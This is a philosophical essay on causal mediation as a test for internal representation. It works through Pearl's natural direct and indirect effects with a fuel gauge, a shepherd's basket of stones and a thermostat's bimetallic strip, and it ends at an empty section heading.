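# Causal mediation of behaviour as a test for internal representation

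## What the test says

In philosophy of mind and cognitive science, a representation is a part of a system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. Researchers posit representations to explain how a person, an animal or a machine adjusts its behaviour to distant things. Someone who sees a taxi coming can step out of its way or hail it, and a common explanation is that a state in the person's brain represents the taxi. The idea is old. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts, Aristotle compared the senses to wax that takes the imprint of a signet ring without its iron or gold. Modern discussion usually starts with the Austrian psychologist Franz Brentano, who argued in 1874 that a phenomenon is mental because it is directed toward an object.

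Philosophers ask whether something is a representation at all (the status question) and, if it is, what it represents (the content question). Most would say that some of the activity in the brain's visual pathways is a representation and that the colour of a neuron is not, but they would like a principle for deciding such cases. Causal mediation is one proposed principle. An experimenter changes an internal state and checks whether the system then behaves differently. If it does, the state affects behaviour, and on the simplest view that is enough to make it a representation.

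### The parts of a fuel gauge

A car's fuel gauge illustrates all the parts of the test. A float in the tank rises and falls with the petrol and sends a signal that moves a needle on the dashboard. When the driver sees the needle near empty, they stop at the next filling station. If we treat the car and driver together as the system, the needle's position counts as an internal state.

That position is a vehicle. Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, defines a vehicle as a physical state or structure that has content, and content as what sets the condition under which the vehicle is accurate. When the needle points to the middle of the dial, its content is that the tank is half full, and it is accurate if the tank is half full. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, also used fuel gauges as an example, and separated what a representation is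 about (the petrol in this tank) from how it represents it (as nearly gone). If the float sticks, the needle can stay in the middle of the dial when the tank is empty. This is misrepresentation, in which a state represents the world as it is not. In a 1988 passage that Egan quotes in *How to think about mental content*, Dretske argued that a system's power to get things right approximates meaning only if the system can also get them wrong.

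Representations have their effects through their vehicles, the physical states that carry content. Egan illustrates this with a device that adds. A pair of physical states causes a third, and the numbers 2, 3 and 5 enter only when someone uses a mapping to interpret those states. An experimenter can therefore manipulate a vehicle, such as the position of a needle, but not its content, so anything the test reveals comes from manipulating vehicles.

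The needle's position also covaries with the fuel level. Over many trips, low readings occur with low fuel levels. Covariation is a regular match between a state and something in the world, and it can exist even if nothing uses the match. For example, the number of rings in a tree stump covaries with the tree's age. A forester can work out the age from the rings, but nothing in the tree uses them this way.

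Now write X for the condition of the world (how much petrol is in the tank), S for the internal state (where the needle points) and B for the behaviour (whether the car pulls in). The chain is X → S → B, with arrows for causal influence. S is a mediator when X has an effect on B through S: the world changes the state, and the state changes behaviour. The view that this report of the chain suggests, the bare criterion, is simpler still:

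An internal state S is a representation if and only if there are two settings, s and s′, such that behaviour B under the intervention do(S = s) differs from B under do(S = s′).

The expression do(S = s) means an intervention that sets S to the value s from outside and leaves its usual causes alone. If behaviour varies from one trip to the next, the probability of B must differ between values of S. In the car example, the experimenter holds the needle at empty on some trips and at full on others, regardless of how much fuel is in the tank, and counts how often the driver pulls in.

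The criterion requires only that the internal state S affect the behaviour B, so a state that nothing in the outside world ever influenced could still satisfy it. To be a mediator, S must also be affected by X. Writers who speak loosely of "causal mediation" as a mark of representation can mean either the weaker criterion or full mediation, and the difference matters when someone proposes a state that drives behaviour without tracking anything.

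### Why intervene

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains interventions with a gas grill described by three equations. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas supply is on, the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and the meat cooks according to the flame if it is on the grill. With the knob at high (3), the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. Intervening on the flame means replacing its equation with Flame = 1 and leaving the other equations unchanged. The meat then comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3, because the intervention changes the effects of the flame and not its causes. In a diagram, the intervention removes the arrows that point into the flame.

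A correlation between S and B lacks this one-way character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the standard example of a barometer. Low readings accompany storms because falling air pressure causes both. If someone sets the dial by coin toss, the correlation disappears, and so does any reason to think that the dial causes storms. Similarly, suppose that a driver never looks at the fuel gauge and stops for fuel only when the engine coughs. The needle's position and the driver's stops are closely correlated because an empty tank causes both, but moving the needle by hand does not make the driver stop. In symbols, P(B | S = s) need not equal P(B | do(S = s)), and only the second probability bears on whether S influences B.

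Some ways of changing S give poor evidence that S causes B. If an experimenter sets a barometer to match the air pressure, its reading will still correlate with storms even though it doesn't cause them. In a drug trial, if being given a pill lifts patients' spirits and they recover for that reason, recovery follows the pill even though the drug does nothing. Philosophers therefore ask for a "surgical" change, one that can affect B only through S. If a mechanic leans across a moving car and prises open the dashboard to move the needle, the driver may well stop, but this is poor evidence that the needle matters because the mechanic's intrusion could have caused the stop.

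### How much of the effect runs through the state

We can also use interventions to measure how much of the world's influence on behaviour passes through a given state. The definitions now in general use come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (2014) restates them more compactly. Let X be 0 for a full tank and 1 for a nearly empty one. Let S(x) be the needle's position when the fuel level is x, and B(x, s) the behaviour when the fuel level is x and the needle is at s. E is the average over trips.

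- The total effect is the change in behaviour when the tank goes from full to nearly empty and the needle follows as it normally would: TE = E[B(1, S(1)) − B(0, S(0))].
- The natural direct effect is the change when the tank empties but the needle stays where it would have been with a full tank: NDE = E[B(1, S(0)) − B(0, S(0))].
- The natural indirect effect is the change when the tank stays full but the needle moves to where it would have been with an empty one: NIE = E[B(0, S(1)) − B(0, S(0))].

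Some invented figures show how these work. Suppose that drivers pull in at the next station on the following shares of trips:

| | Needle at full | Needle at empty |
|---|---|---|
| Tank full | 10% | 80% |
| Tank nearly empty | 30% | 90% |

The total effect is 90 − 10 = 80 percentage points. The direct effect, which reaches the driver through the coughing engine, is 30 − 10 = 20. The indirect effect, through the needle, is 80 − 10 = 70. The direct and indirect effects add up to 90, which is more than the total effect. Most drivers already respond to a low needle, so a coughing engine adds less when the needle is low than when it is high. The sum TE = NDE + NIE holds in linear systems, where the effect of one variable does not depend on the level of another, but not in general.

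For this reason Pearl distinguishes two measures of what a mediator contributes. TE − NDE, here 60 points, is the amount of the response "owed to" mediation, which would disappear if the needle could not respond to the fuel. NIE, here 70 points, is the amount that mediation "explains", which the needle can produce without any direct effect from the tank.

The gap between the two can be as wide as possible. In the 2001 paper, Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if a doctor gives him a certain drug, because the drug causes headaches. The drug works only when aspirin is present. If he gets the drug but his aspirin is held at its earlier level of zero, he does not recover, so the natural direct effect is zero. If he instead gets aspirin without the drug, and aspirin alone does nothing for his disease, the natural indirect effect is also zero. Yet under ordinary treatment he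 recovers, and he would not have recovered without the aspirin.

An experimenter who varied this patient's aspirin only while he was off the drug would conclude that the aspirin made no difference. The bare criterion therefore needs to specify that changing S must change B in at least one background condition. A null result in one condition does not show that S fails the test. The result also depends on which values are compared. If drivers react only when the needle drops below a quarter, a fall from full to half moves the needle but does not change their behaviour. The indirect effect of that fall is zero, even though the needle meets the bare criterion.

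Natural effects are difficult to measure in practice because they depend on the value the mediator would have taken, in the same individual, under a condition that the individual was not in. In human trials, as Pearl notes, nobody can rerun history to observe that value. But an experimenter can often return a simple device to its starting state and run it again.

### Why the idea appeals

A driver who reads a fuel gauge understands it. A theory of mental representation can't put a driver like this in the head, because it would then have to explain the driver's understanding, presumably with more gauges. The bare criterion avoids this regress. If a circuit replaces the driver and steers the car to a pump whenever the signal from the float drops below a threshold, the causal chain from fuel to behaviour still runs, though nothing in it understands anything. Many philosophers want a theory of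 mental content to avoid notions such as meaning in its basic terms because, as Egan explains the motivation, a theory should not appeal to the thing it is meant to explain. The criterion meets this requirement because its only terms are causes and effects. It is also testable, at least where someone can access the state and set it.

The history of psychology gives the test some further support. Behaviourists tried to explain what animals and people do through stimuli and responses, without inner mental states. The philosopher Jerry Fodor was among their leading critics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he argued that people can know about one another's mental states, and learn the words for them, without any logical connection between mental and behavioural terms. Cognitive science put internal states back between stimulus and response.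 In *In Defense of Representation*, Markman and Dietrich (2000) call internal information that mediates between the environment and behaviour the minimal condition that separates cognitive science from behaviourism. A test for causal mediators looks very like a test for what the behaviourists left out, although the bare criterion doesn't require mediators to carry information.

### Sufficient, necessary, or only evidence

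The words "if, and only if" join two claims, and one can be true without the other. People who appeal to the test often mean a third, weaker claim.

The claim that mediation is sufficient means that an internal state is a representation if changing it changes behaviour. A single state that affects behaviour but represents nothing would refute this claim. Researchers rely on it when they stimulate a state, see behaviour change and report that they have found a representation. They often also report what the state represents, which requires a further inference. The needle experiment does not show whether the needle's position represents the petrol in the tank, the height of the float or the strength of the signal, because all three are on the same causal chain.

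If mediation is necessary for representation, a state that has no effect on behaviour represents nothing. A counterexample would be an idle representation, one that is about something but doesn't affect what the system does. People rely on this claim when they disable a state, find that behaviour is unchanged, and conclude that the state isn't a representation. The stricter version of the claim requires that the state actually influence behaviour, while the looser version requires only that it be able to.

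The evidential claim is that if intervening on a state changes behaviour, this gives some reason to think that the state represents. A single counterexample cannot refute this claim, just as one false alarm does not show that a smoke detector is useless. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the result is if the state represents than if it does not. In a system where damage to almost any part disturbs behaviour, the two probabilities are close together and the result is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger when most changes to the system leave its behaviour as it was and this one shifts it in a particular direction.

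The closest published accounts all require more than causal mediation of behaviour alone. Markman and Dietrich's "mediating states" must carry information that the system uses in pursuing its goals, and even with this requirement they offer no theory of what such states mean. Teleosemantics, which explains representation by biological function, requires a representation to mediate between a producer and a consumer that each have their own function. William Ramsey's conditions on a theory of representation, which Egan lists, directly conflict with the bare criterion, because he holds that when a state serves only as a causal relay, there is no representation to explain.

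Dretske requires influence on behaviour only for cognitive representations, not for representations in general. He defines a representational system as one whose function is to indicate how things stand with something else, so a tachometer or a doorbell qualifies. A representation that cannot direct any movement is "causally inert", and so irrelevant to how the system works, but it is still a representation. An internal state counts as cognitive, on his view, only if it can help to control behaviour by means of the properties that make it a representation. Influence alone is not enough, because a representation can have effects that do not depend on what it represents. A photograph of a black horse can cover a hole in a wall, for example, but a photograph of a white cow would cover it equally well.

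## Stones in a basket: counting sheep

A basket of stones can do the same sort of job as a fuel gauge, but its parts are all in view instead of mostly hidden behind a dashboard, so it is easier to see which changes matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes such a basket in *The Simple Truth* (2008), an essay defending the everyday notion of truth, though he calls the stones "pebbles" and the basket a "bucket".

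His narrator is a shepherd in the time before recorded history. Wolves kill any sheep that spends the night outside the fold. Each evening the shepherd can search the fields for stragglers, though there are usually none, or go to bed early and risk a loss. When he goes to bed early, he finds a dead sheep about one morning in ten. He tries divination sticks, clairvoyance and a careful search for reasons to think all the sheep are home, but he loses sheep at the same rate as before. Then he nails a basket up beside the gate. In the morning he opens the gate only a little way and drops a stone into the basket for each sheep that goes out. In the afternoon he takes out a stone for each sheep that comes back. He searches until the basket is empty, then goes to bed.

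We can treat the shepherd, the basket and the gate as one system, as with the car and its driver, so that the stones count as an internal state. X is the number of sheep still out, S is the number of stones in the basket, and B is whether the shepherd keeps searching.

David Chapman (2020) retells the story in *The parable of the pebbles*, a page of his website Meaningness, and proves that the method works. In the morning there are no sheep out and no stones in the basket. Each sheep that leaves adds one to both numbers, and each sheep that returns takes one from both. If the numbers are equal before a sheep passes, they are equal afterwards, so they stay equal all day, and an empty basket means that no sheep are still out.

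Yudkowsky's shepherd has some early failures, and each one breaks a step of this proof. Once, he searches for hours because the basket already had stones in it when he started, so the number of stones never matched the number of sheep. Another time, he had tossed in stones for fun between the morning and the afternoon, which raised the number of stones without changing the number of sheep. These accidents are crude interventions on S, because something other than the sheep set the number of stones.

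### Changing the stones

Suppose someone adds a stone at midday. The last sheep comes home, one stone remains, and the shepherd wastes hours looking for a sheep that isn't there. If someone removes a stone instead, the basket empties while one sheep is still out. The shepherd goes to bed, and the next morning he finds the sheep dead. If he kept a second basket as a check, removing one stone might change nothing, but he has only one basket. Changing the stones changes what he does, so the heap meets the bare criterion.

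Other changes have no effect. In the essay, the shepherd takes a stone from the basket, hands it to a visitor called Mark, and replaces it with another from the ground. His apprentice worries that this has spoiled the count. The shepherd doubts it, and says that if it had, they would find out from a dead sheep or a fruitless search. He then throws away a second stone and declares Mark's hand, which still holds the first, part of the basket. This should work too, as long as Mark keeps his stone and the shepherd remembers to count it. So it doesn't matter which stones are used, or even whether they are all in the basket.

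Painting the stones red would make no difference to a man who never looks at their colour. The essay doesn't include this example, but its apprentice does propose writing "sheep" on the stones, hoping they would then stay connected to the flock without the daily routine. The shepherd predicts that this will fail.

The apprentice also has a theory that the basket works because of the level of the stones, which at that moment is about a third of the way up. Adding or removing a stone cannot refute this, because it changes both the level and the number of stones. A test has to change one without the other. Chapman says this could happen naturally, because the stones near his home are so crumbly that one may break in two when it lands in the basket, which adds a stone without adding any rock. Swapping a small stone for a large one changes the level but not the number.

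| Change to the basket | Number of stones | Amount of rock | What the shepherd does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a stone | Up by one | Up | Searches after the last sheep is in |
| Remove a stone | Down by one | Down | Stops with one sheep still out |
| Break a stone in two | Up by one | Same | Searches after the last sheep is in |
| Swap a small stone for a large one | Same | Up | Stops on time |
| Paint a stone | Same | Same | Stops on time |

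His behaviour follows the number of stones in every row, but at any moment he checks only whether the basket is empty. If five sheep are out and an experimenter removes one of the five stones, he will stop searching after four more sheep instead of five. Until then he goes on searching either way, so an experimenter who watched for only a few minutes would miss the effect.

### Adding stones makes no sheep

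Mark wrongly concludes that, because the stones and the sheep always match, the shepherd could let out a few sheep, fill the basket to the brim and wait for a larger flock to come home. The shepherd has already tried something similar. He hid dollar bills under a blanket one at a time, taking a paperclip from a box for each, and then added an extra paperclip to the heap. When he took the bills back out and returned a paperclip for each, he had one paperclip left over but no extra bill.

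Chapman's proof explains why exactly one was left. The extra paperclip put the heap one ahead, and every later step changed both numbers equally, so the heap stayed one ahead. As with the flame on the gas grill, setting the heap by hand did not affect its causes. The method depends on what Yudkowsky's shepherd calls "making sheep control pebbles." On an ordinary day, someone who sees three stones in the basket can infer that three sheep are out, but someone who puts three stones there can infer nothing about the sheep, because P(X | do(S = 3)) is just P(X).

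Taking a stone from the basket does not change how many sheep are in the pasture at that moment. It can still lead to a sheep's death hours later, through its effect on the shepherd's behaviour.

The stones can be wrong because changing them does not change the flock. The essay compares an accurate basket to a true sentence. The logician Alfred Tarski held that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and the shepherd similarly says that an empty basket is right if and only if the pastures are empty. If the stones in the basket represent the number of sheep out, an extra stone makes them misrepresent that number.

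### How much of the effect runs through the stones

To put numbers on the example, take the end of an evening when at most one sheep is still out. Let X be 1 if a sheep is out and 0 if not, and let S be 1 if a stone is left in the basket and 0 if not. B is now the chance that the shepherd goes on searching. If a stone is left, he always searches. If the basket is empty but a sheep is out, he may hear it bleating and go on searching anyway, and we'll suppose this happens 40% of the time.

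| | Basket empty (S = 0) | Stone left (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No sheep out (X = 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Sheep still out (X = 1) | 0.4 | 1 |

Normally S is 0 when X is 0 and 1 when X is 1. The effects of going from no sheep out to one sheep out are then:

- Total effect: B(1, 1) − B(0, 0) = 1 − 0 = 1.
- Natural direct effect, with the basket kept empty: B(1, 0) − B(0, 0) = 0.4 − 0 = 0.4.
- Natural indirect effect, with no sheep out but a stone in the basket: B(0, 1) − B(0, 0) = 1 − 0 = 1.

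The direct and indirect effects add up to 1.4, but the total effect is only 1. Over 100 evenings with a sheep still out, the stone alone would make the shepherd search on all 100, and bleating alone would make him search on 40. On those 40 evenings either would be enough, so adding the effects counts them twice.

The same overlap appears if we write the table as an equation: B = 0.4X + S − 0.4XS. The last term is an interaction, which means that the effect of one variable depends on the level of the other. *The Mediation Formula* (Pearl, 2011) shows that, for equations of this form, the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect plus a correction, which is the coefficient of the interaction multiplied by the change in the mediator. Here the correction is −0.4 × 1, so the total effect is 0.4 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.

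In his 2001 paper, Pearl had already given a relation that holds with or without an interaction: the total effect equals the indirect effect of a change minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change starts with a sheep out and a stone in the basket, and its direct effect is the effect of bringing the sheep home while the stone stays in the basket. The shepherd goes on searching, so the reverse direct effect is 0 and the total effect is 1 − 0 = 1. In a linear system, the reverse direct effect would have been −0.4, and the two forward effects would have added up to the total effect.

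Some researchers prefer definitions under which the direct and indirect effects always sum to the total effect. Robins and Greenland defined such a pair in 1992, the "pure direct effect" and the "total indirect effect", as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts. Their direct effect is the same as Pearl's, 0.4. Their indirect effect is measured with the sheep out in both terms, so it is B(1, 1) − B(1, 0) = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Pearl objects to calling this difference the natural indirect effect because, unlike the total and direct effects, it does not describe the change from no sheep out to one. *Causal mediation analysis* instead splits the total effect into four parts, one of which is the part that needs both mediation and interaction, −0.4 in the shepherd's case.

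Both 0.6 and 1 are useful for deciding whether the stones do anything. As with the fuel gauge, the first is the part of the response owed to the mediator and the second is the part that the mediator explains. In Pearl's own numerical example, the first is larger than the second. A drug in an invented trial raises the recovery rate by 46 percentage points and also stimulates an enzyme. About 30% of the recoveries due to the drug depend on its raising the enzyme, but only about 7% would occur through the enzyme alone. Pearl concludes that the enzyme is more of a catalyst than a cure. The stone is not a catalyst in this sense, because it is enough by itself to make the shepherd go out on every occasion.

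Nobody could have learned these figures just by watching a successful shepherd. As long as his method works, a stone is left exactly when a sheep is out, so two of the four cases in the table never occur. Observing those cases requires an intervention, or the kind of mistake he made while learning.

### Sheep or goats

Suppose instead the shepherd keeps goats. He drops in a stone for each goat that leaves, takes one out for each that returns, and searches until the basket is empty. Adding a stone still makes him waste the evening searching, and removing one still makes him lose an animal. If goats bleat as loudly as sheep, every number in the example also stays the same. Interventions on the stones can show that the heap affects what he does, but they give the same results whether the heap is a count of sheep or of goats.

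It helps to change the animals as well as the stones. If someone sends a goat out among the sheep and the shepherd doesn't add a stone for it, the heap responds to sheep and not to goats. This is an intervention on X. Only full mediation requires such an intervention, which is a good reason to prefer it when testing what a state represents.

Even this doesn't distinguish between some candidates. The heap might represent the number of sheep in the pasture, or the number of times a sheep has gone out through the gate minus the number of times one has come in. On most days these numbers are the same. Chapman mentions a case in which they differ, where a ewe goes out pregnant and comes back with a lamb. Once the lamb is born, there is one more sheep in the pasture than there are stones in the basket. If the shepherd takes out a stone for every animal that comes in, including the lamb, the basket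 will be empty while one sheep is still outside.

The heap doesn't match the number of sheep in the pasture, though it does match the number of trips through the gate. Most people would say that the heap is wrong, and Chapman advises the shepherd to adjust his count, because the shepherd wants to keep sheep away from wolves and has no interest in trips through the gate. No amount of adding and removing stones would reveal this purpose.

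### Meaning on loan from the shepherd

This suggests the more serious objection that all the meaning in the basket comes from the shepherd. Mark makes a version of it in the essay. When the shepherd says he tosses in a stone whenever a sheep passes, Mark replies that this is an interaction between the stones and the shepherd, and has nothing to do with the sheep. The stones stand for sheep because a man uses them that way, much as a knot in a handkerchief stands for an errand. Philosophers call this meaning derived, because it depends on someone who can already think about the thing represented. If the stones have only derived meaning, they may be a poor guide to states in a brain, since nobody decides what those states will stand for.

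The divination sticks strengthen the objection. On the evening before he builds the basket, the shepherd consults them, and they indicate that all the sheep are home. He goes to sleep partly for that reason, and in the morning he finds two dead sheep. The sheep did not affect how the sticks fell, so the sticks did not mediate between the sheep and his behaviour. Yet it seems right to say that the sticks gave a false report. If so, a user's way of reading something can give it content without any causal link from the world, and the stones' advantage over the sticks is reliability rather than meaning.

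If a different throw would have kept the shepherd awake, the sticks also meet the bare criterion, just as the stones do.

The essay's answer to Mark is an automatic gate. A flap of cloth hangs in the gateway, and when a sheep pushes past, a stone drops from a reservoir into the basket. The fabric is jokingly named "Sensory Modality", from a company called "Natural Selections", which compares the flap to a sense organ. The shepherd then describes how sunlight bounces off a shoelace, enters the eye and sets off a chain of firing neurons. He argues that a sheep can affect a basket without being inside it, just as a shoelace can affect a brain.

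This is a good answer to Mark's claim that sheep can't interact with stones, but a much weaker one to the claim about meaning. The gate only drops stones in, and the shepherd admits that it doesn't work reliably. He still has to take stones out, look in the basket and do the searching. So the gate automates part of the step from the sheep to the stones, but the step from the stones to behaviour still goes through the shepherd, from whom the stones are supposed to derive their meaning.

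We can automate the rest of the shepherd's job with a second flap that removes a stone for each returning sheep, and a lever under the basket that holds the gate open while the basket contains any stones. The gate stays open until the last sheep is in, then shuts. An extra stone keeps it open all night, and it shuts before the last sheep is in if a stone is missing. Changing the number of stones still changes what the system does, even though nobody reads the basket.

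Chapman points out that people can disagree about how many stones are in a basket, because it may also contain flakes, grit and sand. The shepherd's method works only if he picks stones of roughly even size and can tell them from the debris, which takes judgement. The lever responds only to weight, so a handful of sand would hold the gate open as well as a stone would. The property of the heap that matters therefore depends on what uses it: for the shepherd it is the number of stones, and for the lever it is whether the heap weighs enough.

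If mediation is sufficient for representation, the heap in the fully automatic gate represents the sheep. A defender of derived meaning can reply that the heap's meaning now comes from the person who built the gate to protect sheep. The essay hints at an answer when the apprentice says that if the stones did nothing, their auditor, Darwin, would drop them from the daily routine. If natural selection had kept a mechanism because it saved sheep, the mechanism would have a purpose that no builder gave it. But this answer adds a condition about how the mechanism came to exist, which an experimenter cannot test just by adding and removing stones. The automatic gate shows that the causal work can continue without a mind, but it doesn't show that meaning consists only of causal work.

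If the stones get their meaning from the shepherd's thoughts, the objection still leaves unexplained where his thoughts get theirs. If thoughts also need a reader, the regress that arose for the fuel gauge returns. If they don't, some states have meaning without a reader, and it remains open whether causal mediation helps explain why.

### Thirty-seven stones on the way to the fair

Chapman adds to the story a woman from the next town who walks past on her way to the fair, carrying a basket of 37 stones, when there happen to be 37 sheep in the pasture. Her stones could be physically identical to the shepherd's. Chapman thinks hers presumably don't represent the sheep, and he asks what the shepherd's stones have that hers lack.

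The intervention test gives the result he wants. If someone takes a stone from her basket, the shepherd searches for just as long. Her stones don't change with the flock either, so she still has 37 when a sheep comes home.

Chapman explains the difference by saying that the shepherd is doing "ongoing work" to make his stones correspond with sheep, and she isn't. He concludes that representation belongs to the whole history of interaction between the basket, the stones, the shepherd, the sheep and the gate, and that nobody could find it in a snapshot. The test is compatible with the point about snapshots, because its result depends on what would happen if the stones were different, which a snapshot can't show. But the result doesn't depend on the history of interaction either.

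The difference matters if the baskets get mixed up. Suppose the woman stops to talk, they both put their baskets down, and each picks up the wrong one. The shepherd takes out a stone for each sheep that returns, as usual, and finishes on time. By the bare criterion, the woman's stones became a representation as soon as his behaviour depended on them. If representation requires a history of work, it is hard to see how they could have become one, since nobody had done anything to make her 37 stones match his 37 sheep.

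The bare criterion seems closer to the truth in this case. If she had been carrying 36 stones, the shepherd would have gone to bed with a sheep still out, and the obvious explanation would be that his count was wrong. A count can be wrong about the sheep only if it is a count of sheep. With 37 stones it is still a count of sheep, and it is accurate by luck. Chapman could still answer that any basket the shepherd picks up is a count only because of his past and future work at the gate.

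Chapman also draws a much larger conclusion, that people's beliefs are likewise patterns of interaction and are not in their heads. One reason to doubt this comes from his own footnote, where he notes that the basket depends on constant, close causal contact between stones and sheep, whereas people can represent things that they are currently cut off from or that are merely hypothetical. A shepherd can worry about wolves in a valley he has never visited, or plan a fold for a flock he never ends up buying. An experimenter can't vary that flock to see whether his plans respond, because he never has it, but changing the plans would still change what he builds.

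## The thermostat's bending strip

An old-fashioned room thermostat works without a reader. A sceptic could say that the stones mean something only because the shepherd reads them, but the owner of a thermostat can set the dial and leave for a month, and the heater will still come on when the room gets cold.

The thermostat contains a strip of two metals, such as brass and steel, bonded face to face. Brass expands more than steel as it warms, so the strip bends one way when it heats up and the other way when it cools. A screw holds one end to the case, and the free end carries an electrical contact. As the strip cools, the free end swings towards a second contact. When the two touch, current flows and the heater comes on.

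Suppose the dial is set to 20 °C. The contact closes when the strip cools below 19 °C and opens when it warms above 21 °C. Between those temperatures, the heater stays on if it was on and off if it was off. A small magnet beside the contact can produce this gap between the two temperatures, because it holds the strip until the strip pulls hard enough to break free. Without the gap, the heater would keep switching on and off around 20 °C.

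### Pushing the strip by hand

Let X be the temperature of the room, S the bend of the strip, and B whether the heater is on (1) or off (0). If an experimenter pushes the strip into the bend it normally has at 15 degrees, the heater comes on even if the room is warm. If she holds it in the bend it normally has at 25 degrees, the heater stays off however cold the room gets. The bend therefore meets the bare criterion. The room's temperature normally sets the bend, so the bend is also a full mediator.

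The effects of going from a room at 25 °C to a room at 15 °C are simpler than they were for the fuel gauge or the basket:

- Total effect: B(15, S(15)) − B(25, S(25)) = 1 − 0 = 1.
- Natural direct effect, with the strip held in its 25-degree bend: 0 − 0 = 0.
- Natural indirect effect, with the room still at 25 °C but the strip in its 15-degree bend: 1 − 0 = 1.

The driver could hear the engine cough and the shepherd could hear a sheep bleat, but the room has no way to affect the heater except through the strip. (The heater also warms the room, and so the strip, but the experimenter can note the result before that happens.)

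The gap between 19 and 21 °C can still mislead her. The heater stays on if she moves the strip from its 18-degree bend to its 20-degree bend, and stays off if she moves it from its 22-degree bend to the same 20-degree bend. Neither move affects the heater, so she has to push the strip across the whole gap to see that it controls anything.

### A match in a freezing room

Now suppose the room is at −5 °C and someone holds a lit match under the strip. The metal warms and bends as it would in a hot room. The contact opens, and the heater stays off until the strip cools. Markman and Dietrich use this example to show that a system can make errors without being able to correct them.

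Whether the strip misrepresents anything, as it seems to, depends on what its bend represents. The bend is badly wrong if it represents the temperature of the room, but right if it represents the temperature of the strip, because the match did heat the strip. The bare criterion counts the bend as a representation but doesn't settle which temperature it represents.

The match and the fingertip also act at different points. The match heats the strip, which then bends as usual, while the fingertip bends the strip without changing its temperature. Only the fingertip strictly intervenes on the bend, since it overrides the bend's usual cause.

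### What information and goals add

Markman and Dietrich's mediating states have to do more than affect behaviour. Their definition has four conditions, which are each necessary and together sufficient:

1. There is an entity with internal states that change, and some of these are goal states.
2. There is an environment outside it that also changes.
3. States of the environment and internal states carry information about each other, and the information flows in both directions.
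4. The entity has internal processes that act on its internal states and respond to them, and these processes allow it to satisfy its goals.

The system of thermostat, heater and room is one of their examples. The strip's curvature covaries with the room's temperature, and the system uses this to change that temperature, with the goal of keeping it near 20 °C. They say that a system's goals can be merely implicit, and that the thermostat's goals "are not in any sense known to it".

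Requiring a state to carry information excludes some states that meet the bare criterion. The dial's position counts as a representation under the bare criterion, because turning the dial from 20 to 10 °C changes what the heater does, but it carries no information about how warm the room is. Markman and Dietrich would call it a goal state rather than an information state. The power supply also affects whether the heater comes on but carries no information about the room.

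It is harder to settle how much information the strip has to carry. Claude Shannon's 1948 measure gives an average over all the signals a source might send. If the room is cold on half of all evenings and warm on the other half, and the strip always matches it, the bend carries one bit of information about the room. If a draught or a lamp makes the strip wrong on 10% of cold evenings and 10% of warm ones, the bend carries about 0.53 bits. Markman and Dietrich object that such an average doesn't give the content of any particular signal. They instead use Dretske's 1981 definition, which says that a signal carries the information that something is true only if the probability that it is true, given the signal, is 1. When the faulty strip indicates cold, the probability that the room is cold is only 0.9, so by Dretske's definition the bend never carries the information that the room is cold.

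Markman and Dietrich point out that this definition leaves no room for error. Someone who wakes in the night may mistake a pile of clothes for their dog. But if judging that the dog is there carried the information that the dog is there, the dog would have to be there. They therefore apply the strict definition only to low-level features, such as the edges that the eye detects. Some condition in the environment must have activated those features, and they never misrepresent that condition. Higher-level states, such as the judgement that a dog is present, get the information from them with a probability below 1, so they can be mistaken.

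Their solution works better for the dog than for the match. The strip's bend seems to be as low-level as a state can be, and something in the environment did heat the strip. The thermostat has no higher-level state that combines several features into a judgement, so it has no state in which the mistake could occur. Markman and Dietrich can still say that the system as a whole made an error, because its goal is a warm room and the heater is off. But a blown fuse would also leave the room cold, and nobody would say that the fuse misrepresents the temperature.

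They add the requirement about goals to exclude two other kinds of state, which they illustrate with a sunburn and an eardrum. A sunburn carries information about how long someone spent in the sun. It can also meet the bare criterion by affecting behaviour, for instance by keeping the person awake. But a scald would keep them awake just as well, so this effect doesn't use the information about the sun.

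The eardrum is harder to exclude. Its vibrations help people achieve goals, such as crossing a road safely, by passing a signal to the nerves. The strip does much the same job by turning a change in temperature into a movement. It seems arbitrary to separate the two on the grounds that the strip works the switch directly, whereas the brain uses only states further along than the eardrum's vibrations. On that view, putting an amplifier between the strip and the switch would stop the strip from being a mediating state.

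The four conditions concern whether the bend is a representation. Markman and Dietrich deny that the conditions also settle what it represents, and complain that many readers think they do. They compare themselves to Gregor Mendel, who worked out what genes do without knowing the DNA sequences that make them up. What a mediating state means can differ from what it carries information about. So even if the strip meets all four conditions, we don't yet know whether the match made it misrepresent anything.

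### A leech and a thermostat

The neuroscientist Eric Thomson gives a similar definition in The Brains Blog's *Biorepresentations*, which describes how some neuroscientists use the word "representation". He defines a biorepresentation as a structure inside a system that has the role of carrying information about the outside world. Later processes must use this structure to guide behaviour with respect to the same parts of the world.

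His main example is a leech. If someone touches it with medium pressure, pressure-sensitive neurons called P cells fire, and a network of other neurons bends the body away from the touch. The P cells carry information about where the touch was, and the leech moves relative to that place. If they fire when nothing has touched the leech, they misrepresent the world.

Thomson admits that his definition also covers the strip in a thermostat, and that some people may therefore find it too broad. He replies that he wants to explain the behaviour of living things on Earth, and that philosophers can decide whether his notion suits their purposes. In the comments below the post, he says he does not object to saying that the strip represents temperature.

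This is a reasonable reply for a neuroscientist who needs a word for what P cells do. But his definition relies on a role, and he doesn't say whether the role is causal or functional because he doesn't think it matters. It matters in the case of the match. If the strip's role is just what it causes and what causes it, the strip did not fail, because it bent when it got hot. It can fail only if there is something it is supposed to do. Thomson compares misrepresentation to a heart that fails to pump blood properly, which suggests a role of this kind.

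He accepts that an artefact's role is functional, and adds that it depends on us, "so we decide whether something is a representation". The strip's meaning would then come from the people who make and install thermostats, as the stones' meaning may come from the shepherd. Even when the owner is away for a month, the strip is still supposed to track the room's temperature, because people wanted a warm room. The leech's P cells would need another source for their role. Natural selection is one candidate, and Dretske's account of learned indicators offers another.

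### The room, the strip or the heater

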